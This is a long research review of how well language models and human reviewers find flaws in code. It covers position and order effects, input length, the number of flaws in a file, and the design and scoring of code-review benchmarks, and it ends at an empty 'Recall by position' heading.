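Extended reasoning might matter a great deal, because a model that writes notes on each function before it answers restates the late code close to its conclusion and can compare several possible flaws before choosing one. These experiments hardly test the idea. Štorek and colleagues left out reasoning models because of their cost and because the way they work makes the effect of position harder to isolate. Wu's team included three, but gave them short functions and averaged their recall with that of the other models, so the null result can't show that reasoning removes the effect of position in a long file.

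### Three possible causes

Sovrano and colleagues suspect that the position bias comes from training data. If most of the flawed code in that data has its flaw near the top, models may learn to predict flaws there. Their wrong guesses should then also cluster near the top, even in files without flaws, and the bias should appear when they look for flaws but not when they trace what a function does. Training a model on files with evenly spread flaws should remove the bias.

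The clustering did appear in the larger files of the controlled test. Many of the flaws in the real files behind that test were also within the first 10,000 characters, so at least one public source of flawed code is skewed this way. However, SemTrace produced a strong position effect even though it has no flaws to find. The retraining experiment would be the direct test, but none of these teams ran it.

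Another explanation is that longer inputs dilute attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The model gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, so each token gets less weight on average when the input is longer. If this is the cause, the damage should appear in any task that depends on details, grow with input length, and persist no matter how many answers the model is allowed to give.

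The results of Štorek and colleagues partly fit this, since the CRUXEval dip deepened as they added functions. But they also report that frontier models can reproduce code almost perfectly from any position. In the preprint, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B could quote single lines reliably throughout the input but did badly on SemTrace when the function was far from the ends. Llama 3.3 70B was weaker at retrieving lines, but its SemTrace score was more stable. So a model's ability to quote line 1,900 of a file is poor evidence that it can review that line. Thinly spread attention also doesn't explain, without further assumptions, why the end of the input is easy in one task and the hardest place in another.

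A model that stops at the first plausible flaw would do worst on flaws near the end of the file, and its wrong answers would point to code near the start, as in the controlled test. Position would have no effect where nothing else in the file looks wrong, which is consistent with GPT-4o's good scores on late flaws in Lee's clean code. Early stopping also fits the null result, because a model that stops at a decoy and answers "vulnerable" is still right. However, GPT-4o mini favored early functions even when it gave ten answers, which is evidence against early stopping as the only cause. The explanation also does not apply to SemTrace, where there is nothing to stop at.

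None of these causes explains all the data on its own. The most likely explanation is that models settle too early when they search for flaws and also lose accuracy when they have to follow exact behaviour deep inside a long input. A learned preference for the top of the file may strengthen the early settling. Reviewing a long AI-written file involves both searching for flaws and following exact behaviour. Experimental results conflict for the last few hundred lines of such a file, but the longer tests suggest that models will do worse around two thirds of the way down than at the top.

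### When a judge compares two candidates

When a model has to choose between two pieces of work, such as two versions of a fix, position means the order in which it sees them, not a location within a file. The model reads both in full, and position matters if its choice changes when they swap places. A model could have no trouble with late lines in a file and still favour whichever candidate came first.

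In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) measured this order effect in frontier models, using descriptions of machine-learning experiments rather than code. They reconstructed 1,858 experiment designs from published papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw. The typical description had about 1,050 words, and adding the flaw changed about 2% of the text. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and had to pick the sounder design each time. A model guessing at random would be right half the time in a single order and a quarter of the time in both.

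Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier the same year, chose correctly about 66% of the time in a single order, but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It therefore changed its verdict on about 46% of the pairs when the designs swapped places, and was wrong in both orders on about 11%. Opus 5 changed its verdict on between 16% and 20% of pairs.

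Some of these verdicts would have changed even if the order had stayed the same, because a model's answers vary between runs and the researchers mostly asked once per order. But random variation would favour neither order, and when a model was right in only one order, it was usually right when the sound design came first. The researchers had also removed pairs that some of the models solved in both orders, so the rates overstate how often verdicts would change on ordinary material.

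The models could often identify the flaw. When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked the explanations. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first affects how a model then judges the sound one, but they say they have no clear explanation. More reasoning improved accuracy in both orders for every model whose reasoning they varied, with diminishing gains.

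Scoring each design separately removes the order effect but lowers accuracy. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate this way than in a single-order comparison, and the best, Opus 5, ranked the sound design higher in 68.8% of pairs. A team that uses a model to choose between two patches would do better to run the comparison in both orders and treat the result as undecided if the verdict changes.

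### Human reviewers

Human code reviewers show a position effect too. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, most of them software developers, to review a code change made up of five short Java files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and these two files were swapped for about half the participants. One was a corner-case bug, a condition that left out a value it should have covered. The other was a missing "break" statement, which let the program continue into the wrong branch.

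| Bug | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The researchers report that the odds of finding the corner-case bug were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number who found the bug divided by the number who did not, so they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. Recall fell from 61% to 36%. The missing break was also found less often when its file came last, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that position matters for one kind of bug and not the other.

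Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. They do not seem to have stopped looking after finding one bug. Among those who saw the corner case first, 15 found both bugs, close to the roughly 14.6 expected if finding one did not affect the chance of finding the other. Declining attention is therefore a more plausible explanation than early stopping for people, but early stopping is still a plausible explanation for the models. This makes similar curves in people and models weak evidence of a shared cause. About three quarters of the participants believed that position had not affected them, so reviewers' own impressions are a poor way to check for position effects.

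Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests with more than one file, from 182 projects on GitHub, which lists changed files alphabetically. They counted a file as having a latent bug, one that the review had missed, if the next pull request to change it was part of a bug fix. The share of files with a latent bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in position 30.

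This is only an association, and a very weak one. The correlation between position and latent bugs was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. With 756,814 file records, even a correlation that small is statistically significant.

The measure of a missed bug is also imprecise. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the developers' notes, and the bug may have been older than the review that supposedly missed it. The rates cover only files that someone changed again, which helps explain why more than half of them count as buggy even in first position.

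The researchers also did not control for how complex each file was or how often developers changed it. Alphabetical order may put different kinds of file at the top and bottom of the list, and some kinds may have more bugs regardless of how they are reviewed. In the team's earlier survey, 57.6% of reviewers said they did not follow the default order, so a reviewer may not have read the file in position 30 near the end.

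Size is a further problem, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a position 30, and those with more than 20 files had latent-bug rates above 59% overall. The high rate at position 30 may therefore largely reflect pull request size. Fregnan's experiment avoids this problem because every participant reviewed the same five files and only the order changed. It is much better evidence that order affects what human reviewers find, even though it is far smaller, with 106 participants and two bugs compared with several hundred thousand pull requests.

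## How input length and the number of flaws change what is found

Studies that compare small inputs with large ones usually change three things at once, and any of them could lower recall. If an AI system writes 2,000 lines instead of 200, the reviewer has ten times as much code to judge. Each line also has more code around it, which may help to explain the line or distract from it. And if the system makes one mistake every 200 lines, the long file has ten flaws instead of one.

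### More code to judge

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report that performance falls very steeply as the input grows. They gave 150 diffs to five models, as available in March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 Turbo and Minimax M2.7. For 100 synthetic diffs, a program had planted a known bug, such as an off-by-one error or a missing null check, in one of eight code templates. The other 50 were real bug fixes from eight open-source projects. A finding counted as correct if it named the right file, came within five lines of the known flaw and gave a compatible flaw type. Claude Opus 4.6 decided the unclear cases.

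Haiku 4.5 had the highest F1 on the full set. Its scores by diff size were:

| Lines in the diff | Samples | Real samples among them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 | 92 | 0 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 34 | 0.070 |
| over 150 | 14 | 14 | 0.043 |

Kumar and colleagues call diff size the dominant predictor of performance and suggest that 10 to 50 lines may be the best range. The data support both claims only weakly. No synthetic diff had more than 40 lines, and we can tell which rows the real diffs fall in because the selection rules required them to have at least 20. The sharp drop in score between the second and third rows therefore coincides with the change from synthetic bugs to real ones. The best score comes from only ten samples. The size figures also don't fit Haiku's F1 of 0.847 across all 100 synthetic diffs, since 92 of them are in the row with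 0.657. The researchers may have averaged the two sets of figures differently.

On the real diffs alone, Haiku's F1 was 0.066, and the other four models scored 0.05 or less. The totals for all 150 samples imply that the ground truth listed about 236 flaws in the 50 real diffs, or nearly five each, compared with one in each synthetic diff. Haiku made about 100 findings on the real diffs, and its F1 implies that about 11 were correct. Even if all 100 had been correct, recall would have been 42% and F1 about 0.60. So part of the drop in F1 on real diffs comes from the number of flaws listed, regardless of the diffs' length.

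That list is also unreliable. The researchers treated each piece of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug, but they acknowledge that some of these changes may be refactoring (tidying that doesn't change what the program does). A model got no credit for finding a real bug that the fix did not touch. It is unclear which version of the code the models reviewed. Merging a fix removes the bug, and the dataset description doesn't mention reversing the fixes to restore the bugs. If the models reviewed code with the fixes already merged, they would have been right to report very little.

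Haiku did much better on a different set of real changes, the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 pull requests and 136 issues that people selected. Its recall there was 41% and its F1 was 0.364. If the two sets have diffs of similar size, the fall in F1 from 0.847 to 0.066 can be roughly divided into two parts. About 0.48 could come from length and the other ways in which real changes differ from planted bugs. The remaining 0.30 would come from differences between the two real sets, and the difference in ground truth seems the most likely cause.

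The kind of flaw matters too, even in tiny diffs. The synthetic bugs included performance flaws, such as database queries that run once per row or have no limit on how much they fetch. Four of the five models found none of the performance flaws in the whole dataset, although they all found about 70% of the security flaws. The last two rows of the table give the only comparison of sizes within real code, and F1 fell from 0.070 to 0.043 between them. That drop is consistent with a length effect, but with about 11 correct findings in total it could easily be chance.

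In Wu and colleagues' tests on single functions, by contrast, F1 rose with length. They suggest that longer functions may be easier for models to assess. However, the mean F1 was between 0.65 and 0.68 in C, C++ and Java, and a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 0.67 if half the functions were vulnerable. The models may have flagged long functions more readily, which could raise F1 without the models analysing them any better.

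Longer code also tends to be more complicated. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which used data from Tencent, tested whether models could recognize false alarms from conventional bug-finding software. The cases that every method got wrong were in functions that averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than usual. The branching, rather than the length, may have caused the errors.

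There is better evidence that length hurts when a model has to list many things. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests how well models extract signs of an attack, such as web addresses, from malicious scripts. As the scripts got longer, models generally found a smaller share of the signs that simple pattern matching had missed. This happened to one model even though it nearly always returned a complete answer. Similarly, in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), the model often failed to cover every error-handling path or target function as the code grew longer, even when the prompt told it to work step by step. This suggests that the number of separate checks may matter more than the number of tokens.

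In older studies, the model may never have received the flawed line. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on vulnerability detection and found that eight used at least one model with a context window of 512 tokens (roughly 50 lines) or less. A substantial proportion of vulnerable functions are longer than these windows. Misses caused by short windows are not evidence of how well a current model uses a long file that fits in its window.

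### More context around the change

Sometimes the extra text is there to help the reviewer understand the code it has to judge. *SWE-PRBench* tests whether it does. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, who is a different Kumar from the one above, gave eight models the same pull requests with three amounts of context:

| Setting | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | the diff, a model-written summary of the main changes, and brief details of the request |
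| B | 2,200 | the same kinds of material, plus code involved in running the changed lines and, for some languages, a map of how settings reach the code that uses them |
| C | 2,500 | the same kinds of material as B, plus outlines of the tests |

The dataset has 350 pull requests, but Kumar tested the models on 100. In 40 of these the issue was visible in the changed lines, in 40 it depended on other code in the same file, and in 20 it involved other files. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. The score gave the most weight to recall and some to precision, and it subtracted points for invented claims and repetition.

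In setting A, the eight models found 21% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight scored lower in C than in A. Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.190 in A, 0.135 in B and 0.122 in C. Both Mistral models improved slightly from B to C, although Kumar describes the decline as steady for every model.

The largest drop was on issues that depended on other code in the same file, where the extra context should have helped. Sonnet's score on them fell from 0.22 in A to 0.10 in B. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention but acknowledges that length alone can't explain it. The prompt grew by only 10% between A and B, so each token's average share of attention would have fallen by about 9%, which seems too little to halve the score.

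Another possibility is that the added context displaced part of the diff. Kumar aimed for prompts that were 40% diff, 30% code context, 20% test outlines and 10% request details. This leaves about 1,000 tokens for the diff in setting C, whereas A had room for up to about 1,600 after the summary and details. The median pull request in the dataset added 158 lines, or roughly 1,600 tokens, and the software that built the prompts dropped whole files that did not fit. The models may have seen less of the change in C, which would help explain why Sonnet's score on issues visible in the changed lines fell from 0.19 in B to 0.14 in C. It explains the step from A to B less well, because that score barely moved.

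The scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.2 judged whether each comment matched one from a human reviewer, and its labels agreed with a separate application of the same rules in 83% of 30 cases. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged comments on ten pull requests, it ranked the three settings in the same order as GPT-5.2 had, but the two judges agreed least often on setting B, at 72.5%. The prompt also asked for four to six issues in every setting, so a model that found more issues with extra context had little room to report them.

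Kumar did not measure how human reviewers perform on the same requests, so we don't know whether the added material would also have distracted them or how many of the listed issues a second person would have found. The estimate that people are 20 to 40 percentage points ahead assumes human recall of 50% to 70%, a range based on earlier literature.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, tested a much larger change in length and got mixed results. They hid the expected value in a software test and asked seven models to work it out from the project's code. A keyword search chose which files to include, up to a limit of 10,000 or 30,000 tokens. In a separate run, the models got the files that the test actually used, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The percentages of correct first answers on the original problems were:

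| Model | 10,000 tokens, by search | 30,000 tokens, by search | 10,000 tokens, files actually used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0 | 40.3 | 50.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 34.1 | 36.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 40.4 | 37.8 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 54.1 | 55.0 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9 | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7 | 51.9 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 69.1 |

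GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-235B gained about a point from the longer context, DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, and one of the small models gained the most. With 858 problems, differences of a point or two could be chance. The choice of files mattered much more than the amount of text. Providing the right files raised accuracy by 8 to 15 points over the shorter search results, while tripling the context limit changed it by −2.6 to +4.3 points.

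These models were predicting results rather than looking for flaws. Longer search results are also more likely to include a file needed for the prediction, which could hide any harm from the added length. Adding unrelated functions has no such benefit when a reviewer already has the whole file.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested this more directly by adding code from other functions to the code under examination. Of 12 comparisons between different amounts of context, nine showed no significant difference, and in the other three, less context gave better results. Together, these studies suggest that extra context often doesn't help and sometimes hurts, but none of them shows that a modest increase in length is harmful by itself.

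### More flaws in the file

In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) kept file length within a narrow range to study the effect of the number of flaws separately from length. They collected 1,000 GitHub files in each of C, C++, Python and JavaScript, all between 7,500 and 10,000 tokens, or roughly 750 to 1,000 lines. The language model Qwen2.5-32B listed which of 25 common types of vulnerability each file could plausibly contain. It then produced versions of the files with one, three, five and nine of these types, under instructions to make the changes subtle and leave no clues. Four versions of each file gives about 16,000 flawed files, though the paper's abstract says 40,000.

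Five models then received each file with definitions of all 25 types and an instruction to list every type present. The table shows their recall on C files, with the average number of planted types they found in brackets (recall multiplied by the number planted):

| Model | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 (0.7) | 0.24 (0.7) | 0.21 (1.1) | 0.15 (1.3) |
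| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 (0.9) | 0.55 (1.6) | 0.44 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 (0.9) | 0.62 (1.9) | 0.54 (2.7) | 0.46 (4.2) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.95 (0.9) | 0.60 (1.8) | 0.50 (2.5) | 0.45 (4.0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 (0.9) | 0.53 (1.6) | 0.40 (2.0) | 0.30 (2.7) |

When a file had more flaws, the models found more of them but a much smaller share. This is count bias, the tendency to underreport flaws, which strengthens as their number grows. For all five models, recall fell most between one flaw and three. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none uses extended reasoning, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current reasoning models.

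Pushkar and colleagues also report an "ExactFile" score, the share of files for which the model's list of flaws exactly matches the true list. On C files, Qwen2.5-32B scored 70.2% with one flaw, then 7.2%, 5.5% and 2.1% with three, five and nine. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.4% to 5.1%. ExactFile is the relevant measure for someone who wants to fix a file after one review, but it would fall as flaws increase even without count bias. A reviewer with an independent 90% chance of finding each flaw would find all nine in 39% of files (0.9⁹).

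*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Success within ten attempts was below 10% when a file had three or more faulty lines. The low rate partly reflects a strict measure, since models were better at finding some of the lines than all of them.

*Beyond Single Bugs* describes no check that the planted flaws were present. Qwen2.5-32B had to insert all nine in one rewrite, and a model with count bias might well insert fewer. It may also have needed less natural types of flaw to reach nine. Missing flaws could make the fall look steeper than it is, but they can't explain all of the result, since Llama named 4.2 of the nine types on average and Qwen2.5-32B named only 1.3 in the same C files.

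If Llama's chance of finding each flaw were 0.46 in every file, it would have found all nine in about 0.1% of files. It actually found all nine in 5.1%, so its successes must have clustered in certain files. Some files may have been easier, or the rewriting may have worked in some and failed in others.

Precision is suspiciously high, at or very near 1.000 in almost every test. The files came from ordinary GitHub projects, and the researchers assumed that the files had no vulnerabilities before they were rewritten. It is implausible that models that missed so many flaws almost never named a wrong type or a flaw that was already in the original file. If the scoring software discarded wrong answers, precision and ExactFile would be too high, but recall would still be correct.

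Count bias seems real in C and JavaScript, but in Python recall didn't always fall as the number of flaws grew. Llama's Python recall was 0.51 with one flaw, 0.40 with three, 0.51 with five and 0.59 with nine, and the two Qwen models and GPT-4o mini also did better with nine flaws than with three. Mistral's Python figures are identical to its C figures, which is almost certainly a copying error.

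A review tool can miss most known flaws even when it makes more reports in total than there are known flaws. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested review tools on 1,000 real pull requests, half of which had no known issue. The combination with the highest F1, a tool called PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.3 reports per request, compared with 0.95 known issues. It found only 23% of those issues, and about five in six of its reports matched no known issue. These figures are averages over all the requests, so they don't show whether recall falls as the number of issues grows.

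### When count bias looks like a position effect

Count bias can produce an apparent position effect if the reviewer works down from the top of the file and stops after a few reports. Suppose that a file has nine evenly spaced flaws, and the reviewer recognizes each one it reaches with a probability of 80% but stops after three reports. Its recall would be:

| Flaws | Recall |
|---|---|
| First three | 80% |
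| Middle three | 19% |
| Last three | under 1% |

If the file had only one flaw, the same reviewer would find it 80% of the time wherever it was, so the apparent effect of position comes entirely from the other flaws. The effect also depends on the order in which the reviewer reports flaws. A reviewer that listed the most serious flaws first and then stopped would be just as affected by the number of flaws, but would not favor those near the top of the file.

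*Beyond Single Bugs* can't show which of these happens, because the models named types of vulnerability and not lines. The controlled position test can't either, because it allowed only one answer per file. A better test would vary the position of a flaw and the number of flaws before it separately:

1. Collect functions with known flaws, along with the corrected version of each function.
2. Build files of about 2,000 lines from these functions. Replacing a flawed function with its corrected version then changes the number of flaws while leaving the length and surrounding code almost the same.
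3. Ask the reviewer for every flaw and its line number, with no limit on the number of reports.
4. Measure how often it finds one target flaw in each of the arrangements below.

| Comparison | If only position matters | If the reviewer works from the top and stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Target is the only flaw, near the start or near the end | Lower recall near the end | Equal recall |
| Target is in the middle, with eight other flaws all after it or all before it | Equal recall | Much lower recall when the others come before it |

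The second comparison is especially useful because the target's position, the file's length and the number of flaws are the same in both arrangements. If both causes contribute, both comparisons should show a difference. The experimenters would also need to record false alarms that come before the target, because those can also lead a reviewer to stop early.

Reliably detecting a drop in recall from 80% to 60% would take about 80 different target flaws per arrangement, or fewer if the same targets appear in every arrangement. That is several times the 15 vulnerabilities in the controlled position test, but the additional test files could be built automatically once the flawed and corrected functions were available.

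## What code review benchmarks show and what they leave out

Researchers usually compare LLM reviewers on a benchmark, a fixed set of code changes with a list of known flaws. Khan and colleagues sorted the datasets in the papers they surveyed into five domains and 18 tasks. In the papers from the LLM era, nearly 60% of the datasets concern peer review itself, and only one tests understanding of a change as a separate task, compared with 14 in earlier papers. One score for the finished review now often covers several abilities, so Khan and colleagues recommend finer-grained tests, as well as tests that run the code.

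### From pull requests to a list of flaws

Zeng and colleagues built SWR-Bench from the public history of 12 Python projects. They dropped pull requests that had no review comments or were very large, for instance with more than ten commits (saved sets of changes), which left 21,350. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each request's discussion and commit history and listed the changes reviewers had asked for. It did this three times, and the researchers kept a request only if the three lists agreed. They also removed requests where a later bug fix revealed a flaw the reviewers had missed. Graduate students checked 2,000 of the remaining requests, two students to each, and discarded those with only formatting or documentation issues. The final set has 500 flawed requests and 500 with no known flaw.

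These filters make the list of flaws more trustworthy, but the size limit also removes many of the longest changes. The agreement rule probably removes requests with many flaws, because the three lists have to match on every flaw. The flawed requests in SWR-Bench average 1.9 issues and 124 added lines, so the benchmark has few of the inputs where the position of a flaw, the length of the code and the number of flaws should matter most.

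Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, used similar filters for MCR-Bench but followed each request through two to ten rounds of review. Both benchmarks depend on what human reviewers chose to mention, and much of that is minor. In MCR-Bench, 22% of the flaws are trivial, such as misspellings. Only 0.63%, or about 34 flaws, concern security or privacy, which is too few to show how well models find vulnerabilities.

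*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs that someone later had to fix, so its list of flaws depends less on a reviewer's taste. The team took the fixes from SWE-Bench, a collection of real Python bugs, and traced the lines each fix changed back to the pull request that had last modified them. They kept a case only if there was exactly one such request and Claude Opus 4.5 judged that a reviewer could detect the bug from the code. This reduced 2,294 cases to 584, each with one known flaw. However, the request that last modified a line did not necessarily introduce the bug, and the model's filter may have removed bugs that a person could have found.

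*Sphinx* is closer to the review of AI-written code, because a model wrote the changes under review. The listed flaws are the differences between those changes and the code that the project merged. But a difference is not always a flaw, because the model's code may take another correct approach or avoid a bug in the merged code.

The exact locations of planted flaws are known, but these flaws can be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests LLM reviewers on hardware designs, reports that using planted flaws hid the models' misses. Unchecked simulation tests also made the models appear to have a blind spot that they did not have.

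### One comment through the scoring

Suppose a pull request adds a function that averages the response times in a log file. The human reviewer noted that it crashes on an empty log, and this is the only flaw on the benchmark's list. An LLM reviewer comments that the function divides by zero when the log has no entries, and that it never closes the file. The second comment is also true, but no human noted it.

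In SWR-Bench, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the review. It splits the review into separate points and decides, for each listed flaw, whether any point identifies it. The first comment is a hit, although it shares few words with the human's. The second matches nothing on the list, so it counts as a false alarm. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the human had also noted the open file, the same review would have a perfect score. In the 500 requests with no known flaw, every comment counts as a false alarm.

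An incomplete list makes precision too low and may also make recall too high. If the LLM reviewer had missed the open file, its recall would still be 1. Planting flaws doesn't solve the problem, because the original material may already have others. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which uses 150 planted errors, acknowledges that it counts correct reports of older defects as false positives.

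Under this rule, about five in six reports from the best review tool in SWR-Bench counted as false alarms, which put its precision at 17%. If half of those reports described real flaws missing from the list, its precision would be 58%.

Pereira and colleagues count constructive comments that match no known bug as "valid suggestions". With these included, 78% of the comments from Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, were useful, although it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Many of the unmatched comments therefore seem to have some value, but "valid suggestions" include suggestions about style as well as real flaws.

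### How far to trust the judge

Older benchmarks scored a review by how many words or phrases it shared with a human's comments. When Zeng and colleagues asked three experts to pick the better review in each of 1,000 pairs, one such measure, BLEU, matched their choices less often than chance. Language models used as judges do much better at deciding whether a comment identifies a listed flaw. Their agreement with people and with one another was 0.71 to 0.87 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

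*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports similar reliability for vulnerabilities. Its judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two.

Agreement was lower in CR-Bench, where the judge also had to decide whether other comments were useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of three developers on 72% of 60 comments, though the developers also often disagreed with each other. Three judges usually agreed on which reviewer scored higher but gave different absolute scores. Comparing two reviewers under the same judge is therefore safer than comparing scores from separate benchmarks.

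Judging errors should matter less when measuring how a flaw's position in the file affects recall. The judge compares short descriptions of flaws, and there is no obvious reason it would wrongly reject a larger share of hits at line 1,900 than near the start. If it wrongly rejected a tenth of the hits at each position, recall of 0.8 near the start and 0.4 near the end would fall to 0.72 and 0.36, still a factor of two apart.

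### Scores on the main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Size | Languages | Source of the listed flaws | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sphinx* | 2,500 changes, one file each | C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Python | differences between model-written and merged code | checklist score 34.2 among models without special training (GPT-4.1) |
| SWR-Bench, by Zeng and colleagues | 1,000 pull requests | Python | changes that human reviewers asked for | F1 0.194 among review tools (PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
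| MCR-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues | 2,269 pull requests | C#, Java, JavaScript, Python, TypeScript | flaws that human reviewers raised | F1 0.551 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| CR-Bench, by Pereira and colleagues | 584 pull requests, 174 of them used for testing | Python | bugs that someone later fixed | 33.7% of known bugs found (GPT-5 mini) |

Another benchmark, *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), is about the same size as CR-Bench, with 601 cases from 70 Python projects. In Kumar's SWE-PRBench, the best model, given only the diff, found 31% of the issues that humans had noted, which is close to the CR-Bench result.

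Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 in MCR-Bench, the best there, is almost three times the best in the SWR-Bench comparison of tools, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because half of the SWR-Bench requests have no known flaw and can only add false alarms. If the best SWR-Bench tool commented equally often on flawed and clean requests, leaving out the clean ones would double its precision to 33% and raise its F1 to about 0.27.

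Much of the remaining gap may come from the models' input. In MCR-Bench, that input includes the earlier discussion between the developer and the human reviewers. A flaw left unresolved from an earlier round may already appear there, so a model can get credit for repeating it. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same models through PR-Agent, an existing review tool, Haiku's F1 fell from 0.551 to 0.257, and the best score was DeepSeek V3.2's 0.416. They suggest that such tools may lose relevant parts of the context. The drop is consistent with the discussion supplying many of the answers, though the tools also differ from plain prompting in other ways.

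The discussion can mislead models too. In nearly a third of the false alarms in MCR-Bench, the model reported a flaw that the developer had already fixed. Between the second round and the tenth, Haiku's F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.29 and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.60 to 0.50. In the seventh round, Haiku's was 0.48, while GPT-5.2's reached its high of 0.62. The input grows with each round, so its length could explain the declines. But requests that need ten rounds are probably harder in other ways, and there seem to be very few of them.

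The *Sphinx* score is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the share of checklist items that the review covers in flawed changes and 10% on the share of clean changes on which the model makes no comment. A program that never commented would score 10. GPT-4.1's score of 34.2 means that it covered between 27% and 38% of the checklist, depending on how it did on the clean changes. False alarms on flawed changes don't lower the score, which favours long reviews. Training on 41,700 similar examples raised GPT-4o's score from 29.4 to 41.1, but some of this gain may come from learning what the checklists usually contain.

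Severe flaws seem easier to find than minor ones. When GPT-5.2 could critique and revise its own review, it found 46% of the high-severity bugs in CR-Bench and 27% of the medium ones. The two weaker models in the same test showed no clear difference between severities. In MCR-Bench, the average hit rate was 52% for major flaws and 41% for trivial ones.

The best results in the table all come from models released in 2025, so they probably understate what the strongest current models can do. No results on these benchmarks seem to be available for models released in the summer and autumn of 2026.

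### Known bugs with the right file in hand

A smaller test includes a newer model and files long enough to be relevant here. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave examples of bugs the model had found in widely used software. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six bugs that they could link to those examples and that had public fixes. They gave three other models the file containing each bug and asked them to find a security flaw.

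Each model had three attempts per bug, or 54 attempts in total. It could search and read the code but not use the internet, and it had up to 15 minutes for the search. It submitted at most one finding per file, and a second stage then checked that finding. David and Gervais decided by hand whether a finding matched the known bug's location, cause, trigger and impact.

| File with the known bug | Lines | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus | Kimi K2 |
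|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, authentication (two files) | 2,946 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video stream reader, first bug | 3,684 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video stream reader, second bug | 3,684 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video decoder | 2,844 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, network code | 4,461 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Linux, process synchronization | 518 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

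GPT-5.5 also found the second FFmpeg bug once while looking for the first, but this counted as a miss because each attempt had only one target. It is unclear which Claude model took part. David and Gervais call it Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier in their methods ends in a date from May 2025 and appears to belong to the older Claude Opus 4.

File length doesn't explain which bugs the models found. No model found the bug in the 518-line Linux file, while GPT-5.5 found both bugs in the 3,684-line FFmpeg file at least once. David and Gervais suggest that the Linux bug is hard to find because its consequences depend on code elsewhere. They don't break the results down by the bugs' positions, and six bugs would be too few to show a position effect.

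When the models failed, they had usually settled early on another plausible problem in the same file, and the checking stage sometimes accepted it. This behaviour could explain why models in the controlled position test missed late flaws, and here it appears in a 2026 model with tools. This test also allowed only one finding per file, so it doesn't show whether the models would have gone on to find the target if they could have reported more.

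Some of the other findings may have been real bugs. The test also had no clean files, so it didn't measure how often the models would report bugs in sound code. Three attempts are also few, since a model with a 20% chance of finding a bug on each attempt would miss it all three times about half the time. Anthropic describes a much larger search, with many parallel attempts, so David and Gervais do not treat their results as refuting its claims.

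### Recall by position

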